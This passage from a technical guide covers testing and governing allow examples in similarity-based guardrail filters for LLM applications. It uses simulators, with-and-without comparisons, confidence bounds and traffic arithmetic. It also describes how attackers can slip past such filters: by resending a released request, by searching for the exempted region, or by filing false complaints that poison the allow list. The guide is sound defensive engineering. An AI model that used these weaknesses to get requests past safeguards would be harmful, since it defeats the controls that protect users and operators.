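The loop adds each candidate topic to a security profile before the evaluation, so if a live application uses that profile, candidates that the agent later rejects would presumably affect real users in the meantime. Using a separate profile for testing avoids this. The operator should also save the old definition before each change, because the tool's revert command deletes the topic without restoring its previous description and examples.

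### Replaying past traffic

Lakera Guard, now sold as Check Point's AI Guardrails, includes a simulator that estimates how a policy change would affect traffic the product has already screened. According to Check Point's *Configuring policies in SaaS AI Guardrails*, the simulator covers up to 30 days of traffic and shows the share of requests that each of the four sensitivity levels would have flagged, broken down by type of check. An operator can use it while the application is in Detect mode, which reports threats without blocking them.

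The simulator covers only checks that were active during the period, because simulating any other check would require running it on all the old traffic. Check Point does not list allow entries among the settings it simulates. The simulator reports the share of requests flagged, not the error rate. If a more lenient level cuts that share from 3% to 1%, the requests no longer flagged could be false positives, attacks or both, and somebody has to read a sample of them to find out.

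For a similarity-based filter, an operator who is permitted to keep blocked requests can run a more precise replay by comparing the embedding of the new allow example with the embeddings of those requests. Under the override rule with an allow threshold of 0.80, the example can change the verdict only for requests that score at least 0.80 against it. In the running example, those would be R1, the forgotten password, and R3, the forbidden request presented as account recovery. R2, the request about an ex-partner's account, scores 0.64, so it would stay blocked. The list of matching requests may be short enough for one person to read in full.

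### Comparing the filter with and without the example

A direct test runs the same labelled requests through the filter twice, once without the new example and once with it, and changes nothing else. The operator then looks only at the requests whose verdict changed:

| Request | Blocked without the example, passes with it | Passes without the example, blocked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | false positive repaired | new false positive |
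| Forbidden | new missed attack | attack newly caught |

The left-hand column has two lists, the first showing the example's benefits and the second its drawbacks. For A in the running example, the first list contains R1 and the second contains R3.

Under an override rule, or the margin rule in vLLM Semantic Router, the right-hand column should be empty, because adding an allow example can only release requests. If anything appears there, another setting has probably changed between the runs. Under the restricting rule, the first allow example can add requests only to the right-hand column. With a described topic, as in Glean, requests may appear in either column.

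Using the same requests in both runs makes small differences visible. If an operator tested the two versions on separate samples of 100 attacks, catching 85 would be consistent with a true rate of about 76% to 91%, so a drop from 90% would be hard to distinguish from chance. With one shared sample, the operator sees exactly which attacks the allow example let through. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, does something similar for its AI Guard product. When a developer changes a rule, model or prompt, a benchmark runs automatically, and engineers inspect any regressions before deploying the change.

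The choice of forbidden requests largely determines whether the test can reveal a problem. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 forbidden requests on many subjects, and only ten concern access to accounts. If A let all ten through, overall detection would fall by just one percentage point, which the operator might well accept. Most of the other 990 are too far from A for it to affect them. The set therefore needs many forbidden requests close to A. The operator can take some from the logs by ranking correctly blocked requests by their similarity to A, and staff who handle abuse reports can write others. cdot65 gives the equivalent advice for legitimate prompts.

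The test set should also reflect the variety of the traffic. A good overall figure can hide poor results for particular languages or groups of users, according to tianpan.co (2026), a personal blog. An allow example in English might help English speakers but leave other customers blocked, and an average over all requests would not show this.

The operator should test an allow example on requests that were not used for tuning. A threshold of 0.83 separates R1 from R3 because somebody chose it for that purpose, and its success on those two requests is no evidence that it will separate another pair. The operator should divide the labelled requests into a tuning set and a test set before starting, and keep all rewordings of one request in the same set so that near-copies do not appear in both. If the operator rewords the example because of a poor test result, those test requests have become tuning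 data, and the new wording needs new test requests.

Public prompts can also be a poor test of a ready-made detector, because the vendor may have trained it on them. 0DIN's *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to a trained classifier for prompt attacks, lists public datasets that operators should leave out of their samples for this reason. It recommends using labelled prompts from the operator's own traffic, with at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, or 1,000 of each if the operator needs to distinguish a 2% false-positive rate from a 5% one.

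### The effect on a day's traffic

Rates can be misleading when attacks are rare. In an invented example, an application receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. After the operator adds a group of allow examples, the false-positive rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the detection rate falls from 90% to 85%.

| Per day | Without the allow examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate requests blocked | 1,998 | about 500 |
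| Attacks blocked | 90 | 85 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 15 |
| Share of blocked requests that are attacks | 4.3% | 14.5% |

The last row follows from a formula that 0DIN gives for precision, where p is the share of all requests that are attacks:

precision = (detection rate × p) / (detection rate × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

Here p, the share of requests that are attacks, is 0.001. Even after the improvement, about six of every seven requests the filter blocks are legitimate. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, more than 99% of the prompts the same filter blocked would be attacks.

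The allow examples prevent about 1,500 wrongful blocks a day and let through five more attacks, or roughly 300 prevented blocks for each extra attack. On this count, the change is worthwhile if a missed attack does less than 300 times the harm of a wrongful block. That may well be true if the attack gets a shop assistant to discuss politics, but it is much less likely if the attack lets a stranger take over a customer's account.

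The comparison treats the attacks as 100 separate events, each with its own chance of getting through, but real attackers can repeat what works. This kind of filter gives the same text the same verdict every time unless its settings change. If an attacker finds one of the five newly released requests and sends it another 1,000 times that day, the filter blocks only 85 of 1,100 attacks. Its detection rate drops from 85% to less than 8%, although nobody has changed the filter.

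Repeated attempts also make at least one success more likely. If each new attempt had an independent 10% chance of passing, at least one of ten would pass 65% of the time. With a 15% chance, that rises to 80%. An attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often. The average rate is therefore a reasonable guide to careless misuse, but for determined attackers the operator should ask what somebody could achieve by sending the worst released request every day.

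### What a clean test rules out

A test that finds no newly released attacks doesn't prove that there are none. Suppose the new example releases a fraction q of the forbidden requests of a certain kind. The chance that n independent test requests all stay blocked is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

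| Forbidden requests tested, none released | Highest rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even after 300 trials with no failures, the example could still release about one in a hundred such requests. The same formula applies to false positives, so an operator would need about 3,000 legitimate requests without a wrongful block to support Palo Alto Networks' target of 0.1%.

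The bound holds only for requests like those in the test, and only if the trials are independent. Thirty forbidden requests, each in ten slightly different wordings, provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated requests. The bound is also a poor guide to the risk from an attacker who searches for the exempted region. Testers can give the operator some idea of that risk by revising their refused requests as an attacker would, but their results don't provide a similar bound.

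### Who may add an example

Adding an allow example under an override rule weakens a security control, so permission to add one should be at least as restricted as permission to edit the deny list. For enterprise customers of Check Point's cloud product, only the organisation's administrators can edit policies, and Check Point logs every change. Edits take effect within a couple of minutes, which leaves little time to catch a mistake. It would also be sensible to have a second reviewer look at the requests released in the with-and-without test.

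Complaints from blocked users are a natural source of allow examples. But if the filter automatically stores any request a user reports as wrongly blocked, a person whose forbidden request was refused could report it as a mistake, and the filter would then exempt that request and everything similar. Waiting for several complaints doesn't fully solve this, because one person can open several accounts. An honest complaint can also produce an example that is too broad.

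The Prisma AIRS loop could be vulnerable in the same way. If complaints went straight into the prompt file as legitimate requests, the agent would treat blocking them as an error and search for a definition that lets them through. A person should check each label first and can then write a new example describing the legitimate need, which gives the complainant less control over the wording than copying the reported text would.

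### Scope, expiry and logging

An allow example should apply only to the application that needs it. Lin recommends starting a policy at the narrowest useful scope and widening it only after it behaves as expected there. The operator also has to confirm that the scope works as intended. In AISIX, for example, a policy attached to one model does not run when a caller addresses a group of models and the gateway routes the request to that model. The operator would not see this in the test panel, because the panel scores text without sending it through the gateway.

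Each example should have a written reason, an owner and an expiry date. Lin also advises operators to record the configuration version and the event that would trigger a rollback. On the expiry date, the owner repeats the with-and-without test and deletes the example if removing it blocks no legitimate requests. Three months would be a reasonable default, since 0DIN recommends recalibrating about once a quarter and after every update to its detector.

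To log every request that an allow example exempts under an override rule, the filter has to run the deny check even after it finds an allow match, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it would have blocked the request. A useful log entry contains the allow and deny scores, the embedding model and the example that matched. If the log identifies the example only by its position in the list, as in AISIX, the operator also needs past versions of the list, because inserting an example shifts the ones below it. A sudden rise in requests that one example exempts may mean that an attacker has found it.

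Changing the embedding model requires recalibrating the filter and retesting every allow example, because the scores can change considerably. In API7's measurements, harmless requests on unrelated subjects scored at most 0.198 against the English deny examples with text-embedding-3-large, and up to 0.542 with gemini-embedding-001. A deny threshold of 0.55 would have blocked none of the 40 harmless requests with the first model and 55% of them with the second.

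Under an override rule, the allow threshold can fail in the opposite direction at the same time. If the new model generally gives higher scores, an unchanged allow threshold exempts more requests, including forbidden ones that scored below it with the old model. The extra exemptions may hide the problem, because they cancel some of the extra blocks that would have prompted users to complain.
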